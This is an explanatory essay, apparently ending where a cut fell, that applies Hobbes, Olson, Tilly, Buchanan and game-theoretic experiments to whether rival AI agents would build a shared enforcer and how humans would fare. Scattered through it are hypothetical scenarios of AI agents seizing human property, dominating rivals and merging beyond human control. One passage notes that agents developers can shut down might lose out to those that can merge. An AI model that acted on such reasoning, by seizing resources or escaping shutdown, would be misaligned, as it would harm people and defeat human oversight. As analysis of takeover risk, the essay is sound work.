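# Would many competing AI agents create a shared enforcer, and would humans benefit?

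## What a shared enforcer is and why rivals might want one

A shared enforcer is one body that can punish all the main agents in a population for theft or broken agreements, whether or not they chose it. For most people that body is the state. AI agents, meaning programs that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, could one day hold property, make bargains and command force without a state governing them. If many such agents with different goals coexisted, they would need protection from one another, and a shared enforcer is one way to get it.

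*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot, A, that asks another robot, B, to do a job in B's neighbourhood and offers to pay for B's time and energy. Before accepting, B pays C, a program without a body that tracks where all the robots are, to learn whether the price is fair. All three gain from trade, but if there were no courts, police or supervising companies, each might gain more on any given day by cheating. B could take the payment and leave the job undone. C could sell B a false report. A, if its machines are stronger, could stop paying and take B's batteries.

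The first question is whether A, B and C would end up under a common authority with the power to punish all of them. The second is what that authority would mean for a human who owns a workshop next door, trades with all three agents and cannot resist any of them. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a court that kept perfect order among the agents might protect the workshop, tax it heavily or treat it as nobody's property.

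### Hobbes's argument

The classic case for a common authority comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength and wit, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. Since nobody is safely superior, everybody has about the same hope of getting what they want, and two people who want a thing they cannot share become enemies.

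People therefore distrust one another. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house must expect others to join forces and take it, and whoever takes it then faces the same danger from the next invader. Hobbes thought the reasonable response was "anticipation", which meant overpowering others first, until nobody remained who could be a threat. This can happen even if most people are not aggressive, because a few enjoy conquest for its own sake, and those who would otherwise be content "within modest bounds" cannot survive for long against them by defence alone.

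Hobbes called the result war, by which he meant the whole period in which people know that others are ready to fight, not only the fighting. Nobody farms, builds or ships goods when they can't be sure of benefiting from the work. Everyone therefore has a reason to seek peace and to give up the right to take whatever they can, provided that others do the same. But anyone who disarms alone is open to attack, and Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", so a promise to disarm gives little protection unless someone can enforce it.

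Hobbes considered three less demanding arrangements and rejected them. A small alliance does not deter attack, because a few extra fighters can give the other side the advantage. In a large crowd where everyone follows their own judgement, people hinder each other, and a few who agree can defeat them. A union formed for a single war dissolves once the enemy has gone. Hobbes instead proposed that everyone permanently hand their power to one person or assembly, on condition that the others do the same. Conquest can produce the same authority, when a victor spares the losers' lives in return for obedience.

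Several of these steps might fail for AI agents. Hobbes observed that bees and ants live in peace without a ruler because their common good is the same as their private good. Copies of one AI system with one goal might be in the same position, so the argument applies only to agents whose goals differ. The agents also may not be roughly equal. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals than less capable ones, and Hobbes's argument would give an agent strong enough to beat all the others together no reason to submit to anyone. The equality assumption matters even more for humans. If they could not endanger the agents even by plots and alliances, the argument would give the agents no reason to bargain with them.

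Hobbes conceded that kings, who have no common power above them, escape the misery that lone individuals suffer without one. Kings stay ready for war, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, but they avoid that misery because their subjects can keep working behind these defences. An AI agent with its own factories and guards might resemble a king more than a lone farmer, and might tolerate the lack of an enforcer for a long time.

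### Why two peaceful agents may attack each other

The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, turned the step from distrust to attack into a small game. Two agents choose once, at the same moment, between attack and peace. Attacking costs an amount *c*. An attacker who catches the other unprepared gains *µ*. The agent caught unprepared loses *d*, which is larger than *µ* because fighting destroys value. With *µ* = 1, *c* = 2 and *d* = 4, the payoffs are these:

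| | B attacks | B keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | A: −2, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −4 |
| **A keeps the peace** | A: −4, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Both agents do best when both keep the peace. But if A expects B to attack, it loses 2 by striking and 4 by waiting. Each agent's best reply is to match what the other does, so either peace or conflict can persist. With these numbers, A does better to strike if it thinks the chance of B attacking is above one in three.

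That threshold is easy to cross when agents cannot see each other's motives. Suppose each agent knows its own cost of attacking but not its neighbour's, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 3. The third of agents with a cost below 1 attack whatever their neighbour does, because the gain exceeds the cost. A one-in-three chance of meeting one of them makes attacking the better choice for every agent with a cost below 2. Two thirds of agents now attack, which makes attacking better for the rest as well. If the gain *µ* is reduced to 0.1, only one agent in thirty attacks regardless of what its neighbour does, and the process takes more steps, but every agent still ends up attacking.

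Baliga and Sjöström show that the spiral stops if some agents find attacking so costly that they would stay peaceful even when certain of being attacked. If costs are spread between 0 and 6, and *µ* is again 1, only a third of the agents attack. Talk can also help, even though agents can lie without penalty and every agent would like its neighbour to be peaceful. If each agent announces "Hawk" or "Dove" before choosing, moderately tough agents say "Hawk", because they most want to know what is coming. Born attackers prefer to say "Dove", so two moderately tough agents who hear each other say "Hawk" keep the peace. Because the moderately tough agents have identified themselves, the most peaceable agents can risk trusting one another. If the gain from a surprise attack is small enough, and born attackers are therefore rare, peace becomes almost certain. Agents can therefore overcome fear without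 an enforcer in some cases, though talk does little when they gain a lot from robbery.

Scholars dispute whether fear is the whole problem in Hobbes's state of nature, the condition without any common authority. Schaefer and Sohn (2021) recount in *Unravelling into war* that John Rawls and David Gauthier read it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. The table above becomes one if *µ* rises from 1 to 3, because robbing a peaceful neighbour then yields a net gain of 1. Michael Moehler reads it as a problem of assurance, in which reasonable people would keep the peace if they could count on others to do so. Schaefer and Sohn object that fear plays no role in the prisoner's dilemma, and that a simple assurance game cannot explain why war must come, since peace is also stable in it. In their own model, people care about how much they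 hold compared with others, and uncertainty about how much others care is enough to unravel trust, even if no one is a born conqueror. AI agents may not care about status, but those that expect to fight over resources would still have reason to watch who is ahead.

The dispute matters because an enforcer would have more to do if agents gain from robbery than if they attack only out of fear. It would have to catch robbers repeatedly, whereas a credible threat might stop fearful agents from attacking with hardly any actual punishment. In both versions of the table, a penalty of more than 2 on every attack makes peace the better choice whatever the neighbour does, provided somebody is able and willing to impose it.

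### Who pays for the punishing

Punishing a cheat leaves the punisher worse off, while everyone benefits from the order it brings. Each member of a group therefore does best by leaving the punishing to others, which economists call second-order free riding. The group could punish members who fail to punish, but that punishment has the same problem, and so on without end. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) describes this regress and a second problem, which arises when everybody behaves well and nobody can tell who would punish a cheat. Willing punishers can then become rare by chance, and the next cheat meets little resistance.

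In peer punishment, each member punishes offenders directly and at its own expense. This costs nothing while nobody offends, but it exposes the punisher to revenge. In central or "pool" punishment, members pay in advance for a body that punishes on their behalf, and they pay the same amount however many offences occur.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, let people choose between punishing others themselves and funding a shared "police". Players in groups of five could put €0.50 into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and shared out. They could also pay €0.50 to fine a non-contributor €1 themselves (peer punishment), or pay €0.50 beforehand to the police, which fined every non-contributor €1 for each player who had paid. At first, players who contributed to the pot but not to any punishment escaped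 fines, and groups made little use of either method. Once the rules fined these players too, most players in a group chose the police in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds. The arrangement was stable because anyone who stopped paying for the police lost money. But in the groups that had only the police option, the same change cut average earnings by about a third, and players would have gained by switching to peer punishment. An enforcer can evidently last even when it isn't the best arrangement for those who pay for it. However, the experimenters imposed the fines on players who didn't pay for punishment, so the result does not explain how a group without any authority would start imposing them.

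*Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder et al., 2016) comes closer to that beginning. Its 350 participants played twenty rounds in groups of five. Each unit a player gave to the group project returned 1.5 units to the group but only 0.3 to the giver. In groups where everyone held equal power to punish, contributions fell steadily. In groups where members could transfer some or all of that power to another member, contributions rose slightly. When the experimenters imposed the same pattern of transfers on other groups, contributions fell again. Being free to choose the punisher seems to have mattered more than concentrating power.

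Even with free choice, cooperation rose in only 17 of 27 groups. Those groups differed from the rest in giving power to a member who had reliably punished free riders before. The powerful members also earned less than average, so the system depended on people who punished at their own expense. AI agents with goals of their own might not be willing to do that. The players' power was also limited. A holder could reduce others' earnings but not collect them as tax, and members could take their power back at the start of any round.

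A central punisher also depends on what it can observe. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* found that a monopoly ended the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation. Central punishment can also arise without a formal decision. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) observed groups that tacitly left punishment to their strongest member, even when punishing left that member worse off. By contrast, in Mancur Olson's and Charles Tilly's accounts of the state, armed men take control and then keep order because it benefits them.

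### States and private orders

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state by its means rather than its aims, as the association that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a territory. Other people and institutions, such as a guard who throws out a thief, may use force only as far as the state permits. The people under the state must also, for the most part, regard its claim as rightful.

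A shared enforcer has a looser definition than Weber's state. It needs power over all the main agents, but they don't have to believe in its right to rule, and it doesn't have to control a territory. If its members are programs that run on computers in many countries, its power might extend to them wherever they run.

A private order is a system of rules that its members make and enforce without a state. A traders' association that expels cheats is one example. A private order may have a central punisher, such as a disciplinary committee, but it claims no monopoly on force, and its heaviest penalty is often the loss of future business. Reputation systems, which let agents look up one another's past conduct, can work without a committee. These systems are weakest against an agent that stands to gain more from one large robbery than from all its future trade.

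Some designers of agent economies hope to solve this problem with automation. *AgentCity* (2026) quotes Hobbes's line about covenants and proposes "the sword without the sovereign" in the form of smart contracts, which are programs on a shared digital ledger that carry out an agreement's terms automatically. If B posts a deposit, such a program can pay it to A when B fails to deliver, but it cannot stop A's machines from taking B's batteries. Smart contracts can enforce only what the ledger controls, so someone still has to enforce the rest. Humans also set the basic rules in AgentCity, so the design assumes the agents accept a human authority.

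### Where AI agents stand in late 2026

AI agents now work in large teams and pay one another, but they are subject to human law and to companies that can switch them off. In September 2025, Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expected agents to trade on a scale and at a speed that humans could not directly oversee. They thought that without deliberate design, this economy would emerge by accident with few barriers between it and the human economy, so a crash among agents could spread to people.

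*AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes test environments in which agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep running. Without any economic instructions, the agents produced and exchanged goods, gave one another temporary support and negotiated over access to opportunities. Hobbes's problem starts with agents that have something to lose, as these did, but trade under scarcity is very different from armed rivalry.

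The law deals with the agents' owners rather than the agents themselves. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes agents that have been authorized to find trading partners and make payments, but the legal principal, the party in whose name they act, is still a person or an institution. If B cheats A today, A's owner can pursue B's owner in court. Platforms also have rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes a hosting platform as setting what its agents may do, how it settles their conflicts and what happens when they break a rule. Agents that meet on the open internet have no such shared rules and no common way to resolve a dispute. They come closest to Hobbes's condition, but a court can still reach their owners and a company can still turn off the machines they run on. AI agents would be in a state of nature only if both safeguards failed.

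## The view that the strongest agent would impose order

If the law and the companies could no longer control AI agents, an enforcer could emerge without any agreement among the agents. One agent might be strong enough to make the rest obey, and might gain more by ruling them than by robbing them. Hobbes allowed for this when he wrote that conquest can produce the same authority as agreement. Later writers went further and argued that governments normally begin by force.

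### A protection racket that became the state

In a 1985 essay, the American sociologist Charles Tilly compared the making of European states with organised crime. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people for protection against it. Tilly thought many governments fitted this description, because they provoke or invent foreign threats, and because their own soldiers and tax collectors are often the largest danger their subjects face. He thought self-seeking men with armies explained European history better than a social contract does.

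War drove the process. A lord who wanted to beat his rivals needed men, food and weapons, and he took them from the people he controlled. To keep taking them year after year, he needed tax offices, courts and police, which outlasted the wars. He also had to disarm the powerful nobles in his own territory, whose private armies might join an enemy. The Tudors broke up the English lords' armed bands and tore down their fortresses. In France, Louis XIII and Cardinal Richelieu began destroying the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s. By the late eighteenth century most European monarchs had permanent armies that no subject could match, though few of their predecessors had set out to build a state.

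Tilly explained how rulers profit from protection using a calculation by Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice. A prince who can hold off enemies and control his subjects for £50 million, but can raise £75 million in taxes, keeps £25 million as tribute. Some of his subjects may profit too. A merchant who pays the prince £10 for safe access to world markets has a £5 advantage over a foreign competitor who pays his own prince £15.

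Ordinary people who resisted vigorously also won rights, courts of appeal and assemblies from their rulers, and these limited what later rulers could do. Tilly contrasted this with newer states that got their weapons and training from foreign patrons. Their rulers had never needed to bargain with the population for the means of war, and their armies were more powerful than any other institution in the country. An AI enforcer whose own factories built its machines would be closer to those rulers. It could fight without human soldiers, lenders or taxpayers, so human resistance might do little to hinder it. Tilly drew his argument from a few centuries of European history and admitted that the essay did not prove it.

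### The stationary bandit

The American economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained why people might prefer a ruler of this kind to no ruler. He first ruled out the possibility that a large population would establish order by agreement. In a society of a million people, someone who helps to establish order makes the whole effort themselves but gets only about a millionth of the benefit. Olson wrote that nobody had ever found a large society that obtained order through an agreement among its members. Hunter-gatherer bands of 50 or 100 people can reach such agreements, because each family gets a large share of the benefit and can make its cooperation depend on what the others do. A dozen very powerful AI agents would be more like a band than a society of a million, so Olson's case for imposed order is much stronger for a large population of agents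 than for a small one.

Olson found his alternative while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily, but his army suppressed bandits and defeated a large roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he too lived by taking their property.

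Roving bandits have no stake in next year's harvest, because whatever one gang leaves, another may take. People stop producing, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out can take part of the harvest every year, and people go on working because they keep the rest. He also forbids them to rob or kill one another, since every victim is one of his taxpayers. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and a roving bandit to a wolf.

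This avoids the problem of second-order free riding, because Olson's ruler collects so much of the benefit of order in taxes that he gains by punishing thieves even if nobody else helps.

Olson also thought that force would not produce an autocrat if no leader could defeat all the others and their followers were too mixed together to split into separate small territories. The leaders would then do best to share power and set up independent courts to protect themselves from one another. He thought this had happened in England in 1689, after civil wars that no side had won for good. AI agents that run in the same data centres and trade in the same markets would also be hard to separate into territories, but their rivalry could still end in either a balance of power or a single winner.

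### How much the ruler takes

Suppose people in a territory would produce goods worth 100 if nobody taxed them, and a tax at rate *t* discourages work, reducing output to 100(1 − *t*). The ruler collects *t* × 100(1 − *t*).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler takes | Producers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |

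The ruler's revenue peaks at a rate of 50 per cent, where he takes 25 and the producers keep 25. He stops there only because a higher rate would shrink output enough to reduce his revenue. Raising the rate from 25 to 50 per cent brings him 6.25 more and costs the producers 31.25.

Olson and the economist Martin McGuire formalised the argument in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) restates the model. The ruler chooses a tax rate *T* and an amount *G* to spend on public goods such as courts, defence and roads, which raise output *Y*. He maximises *T·Y − G*, his revenue minus his spending. He raises the tax until a further increase would bring in no more revenue, and spends until the last unit of *G* adds 1/*T* to output, which is 2 at a tax rate of 50 per cent. At that rate, he will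 pay 1 for a patrol that adds 3 to output, because he collects 1.5 of that in tax. He won't pay 1 for a bridge that adds 1.5, because he would collect only 0.75, even though the bridge is worth more than it costs.

The result changes if the rulers also earn income in the economy they tax, because a higher rate then reduces their own earnings as well as everyone else's. In the example above, leaving public goods aside, a ruling group that earns a third of all market income does best with a tax of 25 per cent, and a group that earns half of it does best with no tax at all. McGuire and Olson call a group with a large enough share a "super-encompassing" interest and prove that it redistributes nothing to itself. If a coalition of AI agents ran the enforcer and also earned most of the income, humans who paid the same tax rate would benefit from its restraint. But a coalition that could tax humans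 separately would lose none of its own earnings by doing so, and would charge them the full 50 per cent.

Local self-government might not help the humans much. Azfar and McGuire consider an autocrat who lets a province elect a government that can levy its own tax and spend it on the province's people. They find that this government would choose not to tax or spend at all. In the example, suppose a human town council raised 1 in extra tax. Output would fall by 2, and since producers keep half of output, they would lose 1 in income on top of the 1 in tax. Spending the money on public goods would raise output by 2, of which producers would keep 1. They would lose 2 and gain 1, because the ruler's tax is already too high for another to be worth adding.

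### When the bandit stops acting like an owner

All this assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power. Olson argued that a ruler gains by seizing any asset that will yield less tax during his time in power than it is worth now. If a machine is worth 40 and yields 5 a year in tax, then, ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last twenty years should leave it with its owner, and one who expects to last three years should take it. Owners have little reason to trust a ruler's promise not to seize their assets, because no judge can enforce it. Researchers have since been able to test this part of the theory by studying armed groups in eastern Congo. An AI ruler would not age, and could plan for centuries if it expected to stay in power. But if it expected a newer system to overtake it next year, it would have a roving bandit's incentive to take whatever it could now.

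A patient ruler may still block development. *When is a State Predatory?* (1999), a working paper by the economist James Robinson, argues that development usually changes who holds power, so those in power have a reason to prevent it. A ruler with a large stake in the country and a long future has more to lose from being replaced, and may therefore be more predatory. By this reasoning, a secure AI enforcer might pay for courts but refuse to fund anything that made humans better able to challenge it.

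Another objection is that some rulers want other things more than money. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson partly answered this. He recognised that autocrats spend mostly on armies, prestige and conquest, and thought this was why they wanted so much revenue. An AI agent with an unusual goal would probably want resources for it too. Under Olson's theory, though, the agent would have reason to protect its subjects only if letting them work and taxing them were the best way to get those resources.

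### Why the second-strongest stops stealing

Olson's ruler already has a monopoly on theft. In *The Emergence of Enforcement*, Anderlini, Felli and Piccione (2024) start earlier, with agents who have only their own strength, and ask why the strong would leave the weak alone.

In their example, two agents start with 100 each. If they cooperate, each ends with 110. The stronger agent can instead arm itself and take 80 from the other, which is powerless, but this destroys the gain from cooperation. If the stronger agent loses 40 through the theft, it ends with 100 + 80 − 40 = 140, and the other ends with 20. Since 140 is more than 110, they do not cooperate.

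If a third agent, stronger than both, is added, the most profitable total for it to steal is also 80. If the first two cooperate, it takes 40 from each, leaving each with 110 − 40 = 70. The middle agent could still rob the weakest, but in the model it is easier to steal from someone who is holding stolen goods. The top agent would then leave the weakest alone and take 120 from the middle agent, which would lose the stolen 80 and much of its own property. The middle agent therefore does better by cooperating.

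The paper is inconsistent about one number. It puts the middle agent's cost of stealing 80 at 40 in the first case and at 60 in the second. Its cost formula is *s*²/320 + *s*(160 − *h*)/320, where *s* is the amount stolen and *h* is what the victim has stolen from others. With *s* = 80 and *h* = 0 this gives 60. The stronger of two agents should therefore end with 120 and not 140, and the other results are as follows:

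| | Top agent's profit | Middle agent ends with | Weakest ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No top agent, middle agent steals | – | 120 | 20 |
| Top agent, others cooperate | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Top agent, middle agent steals | 45 | 0 | 20 |

The correction doesn't change any agent's choice. Stealing still yields more than cooperating when there is no top agent (120 against 110) and less when there is one. At a cost of 40, the middle agent would get 20 from stealing, which is also far below 70.

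The weakest agent gains from the new arrangement and the middle agent loses, even if the top agent doesn't take equally from both. If the top agent took its whole 80 from the weakest, the weakest would keep 30, which is still more than 20. But the weakest gains only because a stronger neighbour was robbing it before. If it had lived alone with its 100, the top agent's arrival would have made it poorer. Humans might therefore welcome an AI enforcer if other agents were already preying on them, but would have much less reason to if they were safe.

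The top agent also makes more from punishing a thief (45) than from collecting in peacetime (20), so it will punish theft without encouragement but has no reason to prevent it. Anderlini and colleagues show that theft can become widespread when many middle agents each have a weaker neighbour to rob. If they all steal, the top agent spreads its 120 across all of them. With more than twelve thieves, each nets 20 from its own theft and loses less than 10 to the top agent, which leaves it with more than the 10 it could gain by cooperating. The same population could also settle into peace, and the model does not predict which will happen. In a single chain of strength, where every agent is either above or below every other, at most two agents steal.

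The peaceful result depends on several assumptions, the most important being that stolen goods make a thief easier to rob. Without that assumption, almost any pattern of theft can persist in the model. Anderlini and colleagues are thinking of goods that can be stored and carried off, and they cite evidence that early states grew up around grain rather than root crops. They acknowledge that a thief might spend its gains on defence, but leave this out because they see it as belonging to a more developed society. AI agents could do it from the start. An agent that stole computers or robots might be stronger within hours, which would make it harder for the top agent to punish.

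In the model, theft also gets harder as the total taken grows, so the top agent takes 80 from cooperating subjects however many there are, and each subject loses less as the population grows. An enforcer that could easily copy its tax-collecting software might not face this limit. The model also rules out rebellion, because agents that choose to cooperate cannot arm themselves later. Finally, it assumes that one agent is stronger than all the others from the start, so it shows what such an agent would do but not how it became the strongest.

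### Rulers who are worse than bandits

Whether producers are better off under a ruler who takes half their output depends on how much bandits would otherwise take. In the example above, if theft discourages work as much as a tax does, a ruler who takes 50 per cent leaves producers with 25. Bandits who take 80 per cent leave them with 4, but bandits who are too disorganised to take more than 30 per cent leave them with 49. In *Do Pessimistic Assumptions About Human Behavior Justify Government?*, Powell and Coyne (2003) criticise McGuire and Olson for comparing the ruler only with an anarchy in which bandits destroy all reason to produce. Powell and Coyne argue that anyone who assumes the worst about people without a government should assume the same about the people who run one.

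Moselle and Polak (2001) reach the pessimistic conclusion in *A Model of a Predatory State*. The rulers in their model tax for their own benefit, as Olson's do, but the resulting state can leave both output and ordinary people's welfare lower than under organised banditry or anarchy. Public goods do not necessarily help, because the rulers choose the ones that increase revenue. Once taxes have adjusted, people may be worse off than if the state had been unable to provide those goods. For example, a road might help a farmer get crops to market but also make it easier for the tax collector to reach the farm.

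Moselle and Polak find that people can produce less and live worse even when the state is weak and has only begun to replace banditry. The damage is particularly great if corrupt rulers strike private deals with the bandits. In their 1997 version, these deals increase the state's revenue, so a ruler may prefer them to suppressing the bandits. Their pessimistic conclusions also hold when a long-lived king rules and the population forms expectations about his taxes, so expecting to rule for a long time does not guarantee that a ruler will treat the population well.

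Anderlini and colleagues point out that no enforcement emerges in Moselle and Polak's model. One reason they give is that the model lacks their assumption that thieves are easier to rob. The hopeful result therefore depends heavily on an assumption that may not hold for AI agents. Olson's argument works without that assumption, but only if anarchy is very bad.

### Subjects with nothing to tax

In every version of the theory, the ruler looks after people because of what he can take from them later, so he has little reason to govern people who have nothing to take. Olson noted that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves or subjugate another tribe, since captives could not produce enough beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. Moselle and Polak similarly suggest that poverty may cause statelessness, although others had assumed the reverse.

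Being ignored might suit humans if they owned nothing that the enforcer wanted. But the workshop next door to the three robots has land and a power supply. Suppose it would produce 100 a year untaxed. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, it produces 50 and pays the enforcer 25. If protecting the workshop costs 2 a year, the enforcer keeps 23, which is more than the 5 a year it could make by using the site itself. Then other agents learn to make the same goods so cheaply that the workshop would produce only 20 untaxed. At the same tax rate, it now produces 10 and pays 5, which leaves the enforcer 3 after the cost of protection. The enforcer would now make more each year by taking the site, so even a patient ruler would take it.

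In a later version of his paper, Robinson (2001) finds that rulers tend to neglect productive public investment in countries that are rich in natural resources and poor in human skills. If machines did nearly all the work, the enforcer could neglect humans in the same way, however skilled they were, because their skills would add little to its revenue while their land and energy kept their value. Olson's ruler forbids murder to keep his taxpayers alive. Humans without property would have nothing for the enforcer to take, but that also means they could not count on it to stop others from harming them.

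## The view that AI agents would create an enforcer by agreement

Olson's doubts about order by agreement apply less to a small group of powerful agents, all of whom could gain by spending less on robbery and defence. AI agents might also be able to build their enforcer and check how it would behave before giving it any power, which no human founders of a state could do.

### Buchanan's disarmament contract

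In "Constitutional Contract", a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the American economist James Buchanan imagined two people on an island without law. Each can live from their own work but can also steal what the other has stored. They adjust how much effort they put into growing food, guarding it and stealing until neither can do better by changing only their own behavior. Buchanan saw some order in this, because both people know roughly what they will end up with and can bargain from there.

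Their first bargain is a partial disarmament, in which each agrees to guard and steal less if the other does the same. Both then have more time to grow food, and neither has to accept that the other has a right to anything. Unlike Hobbes, Buchanan did not assume that the parties are equal, and he showed that a skilled thief may need payment before agreeing to stop. Suppose A has 60 and B has 30 while B steals, but they would have 90 and 10 if each lived off their own work. B would refuse a simple ban on theft. If A first gives B 25, the ban leaves them with 65 and 35, and both gain.

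A party too weak to steal gets much worse terms. Buchanan allowed for a "slave contract", in which the weak work for the strong in return for a little more than bare subsistence, because without a contract they might not get even that. In his theory, what people can demand depends on what they could get by fighting, so the owner of the workshop next to the three robots would have little to bargain with.

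Two people can keep such a contract going because each knows that cheating would restart the stealing. In a large group, one person's cheating hardly affects what the others do, so everyone is tempted to cheat. Buchanan therefore expected the parties to hire an outside enforcer, much as two boys playing marbles might appoint a referee. The boys choose the rules, and the referee decides only whether someone has broken them. Ideally, he wrote, enforcement "might be mechanically programmed in advance of law violation". But he saw no obvious way to restrain an enforcer strong enough to enforce the contract.

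### An experiment with and without a government

In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) tested how much a group gains from a common authority. Students at the University of Pittsburgh played thirty rounds in groups of ten. In each round, every player chose to be a producer or a predator. Producers divided their time between making goods and defending them. The more time they spent on defence, the smaller the share of the goods predators took. The theory predicted that seven players would become predators and the other three would spend 70 per cent of their time on defence. A predator would then earn $0.60 a round and a producer $0.41.

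In half of the sessions, an eleventh student acted as a government and set the level of defence for all producers before the others chose their roles. With defence at 80 per cent, producing paid better than preying, so in theory everyone would produce and earn $1.20.

The students' behavior was close to both predictions. Over the last ten rounds, an average of slightly more than seven players in ten were predators without a government, compared with 0.57 in ten with one. Without a government, producers often defended too little, and in three rounds across two sessions everyone chose to prey, so nobody produced anything.

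The government ended the robbery, but producers still lost four fifths of their time to defence. Under the experiment's payoff formula, each player would have earned $6 a round if everyone had produced and nobody had needed defence. Some of the students in charge lowered defence to 70 per cent to move towards this, but between four and eight players quickly became predators. Players who could make binding promises not to steal might have earned far more than any of these groups did.

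Duffy and Kim paid the government the same as a producer, so it could not profit from exploiting its subjects. They also created the government role and assigned it at random. Their experiment shows how much producers benefit from an authority that shares their interests, but not whether players would agree to create one or could keep its interests aligned with their own.

### Why agents might fight when both prefer a deal

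Suppose A and B both want a power station worth 10. If they fought over it, A would win 90 per cent of the time and each side would lose 1 in the fighting. A expects 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from a fight, and B expects 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. Any split that gives A more than 8 and less than 10 is better for both than fighting. The gap between 8 and 10 equals the combined losses from the fight, so a split that both prefer exists whatever the odds, as long as fighting causes some loss.

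The agents may still fight if one of them has hidden strength. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B is as weak as it looks, and a 20 per cent chance that B has hidden machines that would make the fight even. If B does have them, fighting would give each agent 4 on average.

| A offers B | If B is weak | If B is strong | A expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | B accepts, A gets about 10 | B fights, A expects 4 | about 8.8 |
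| Slightly more than 4 | B accepts, A gets about 6 | B accepts, A gets about 6 | about 6 |

A does better with the low offer, although it leads to a fight one time in five. A strong B cannot prevent the fight by announcing its strength, because a weak B would say the same. The strong B could show A the machines, but A might then prepare for them.

Agents can also fight when nothing is hidden, if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose the power station yields 10 a year for five years. A and B are equally strong today, but from next year A would win 90 per cent of the time. A war today would settle who owns the station for all five years and cost each side 1, so B expects 0.5 × 50 − 1 = 24 from attacking now. If B waits, it can get at most 10 this year. Next year A could get 0.9 × 40 − 1 = 35 by fighting for the remaining 40, which leaves B at most 5. Waiting is therefore worth at most 15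 to B, so B attacks. An equal split every year would give each side 25, which is better for both than war. A would promise this today, but B knows that A would gain by breaking the promise next year.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), citing the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, says that a key reason rational actors sometimes fail to cooperate is that they cannot make credible commitments. This problem is especially important for AI agents because an agent that gets new hardware or a better design could quickly become much stronger.

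### Merging and joint enforcers

Agents that cannot trust each other's promises could merge into one. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared the choice between trading and merging with that of two companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what each hides from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems, but employees put their own interests ahead of the company's. Two AI agents might avoid that problem too, by creating a third agent that pursues a weighted average of their goals and transferring everything they own to it.

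A merger would go through roughly these steps:

1. A and B agree on how much weight each one's goal will have. Each needs to know how strong the other is, because that affects how much weight it can demand.
2. They design the new agent. Each must be able to check that the design would pursue the agreed goal, even in situations that neither has met before, and that the other has not hidden a flaw in it.
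3. They build it together. Each must check that the finished machine runs the agreed design and nothing else.
4. They hand over their property and weapons. Each must check that the other keeps nothing back. They can make this step safer by designing the new agent to serve only A if B fails to hand over, and only B if A fails to.
5. They shut down. Each must check that no copy of the other is still running somewhere else.

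Even at the first step, giving the new agent a weighted sum of both goals can leave one side with nothing. Suppose A's goal has a weight of 0.6 and B's has 0.4, and the new agent has ten units of energy that would serve either goal equally well. Every unit adds more to the weighted total if it goes to A's goal, so B's goal gets none. B would have to insist on a different formula, or on a lottery that sometimes gives its own goal the larger weight.

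Dai thought that checking a new agent as it is built would be much easier than proving what an existing agent is running. If so, he suggested, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent. Agents might also rewrite themselves to share one goal, with a trusted third party checking that they all did. But he noted that this process might stop when only two groups were left, because there would be no third party.

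In 2019 Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that merged agents would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. He also warned that if developers keep the power to shut down or alter an agent, it could not merge with agents that humans don't control, so it might lose out to agents that can merge.

Agents that want to keep their own goals could build something more limited, a joint agent whose only purpose is to enforce a treaty between them. They would have to give it enough force to defeat any member that broke the treaty. In the example of the power station, it could guarantee B's half for all five years, so B would have no reason to attack in the first year. The members could contribute to it once, at the start, and it would then punish cheats because that was its goal. This would avoid second-order free riding. If its makers had checked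 its goal properly, they would not have to fear that it would use its power for itself, as Buchanan feared human enforcers would.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that, with enough investment, institutions run by AI as capable as humans could faithfully pursue almost any set of values until something outside stopped them. A treaty with such an enforcer would be very credible. But a mistake in the enforcer's goal could last just as long, since no member would be strong enough to correct it.

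### Whether agents can check one another's promises

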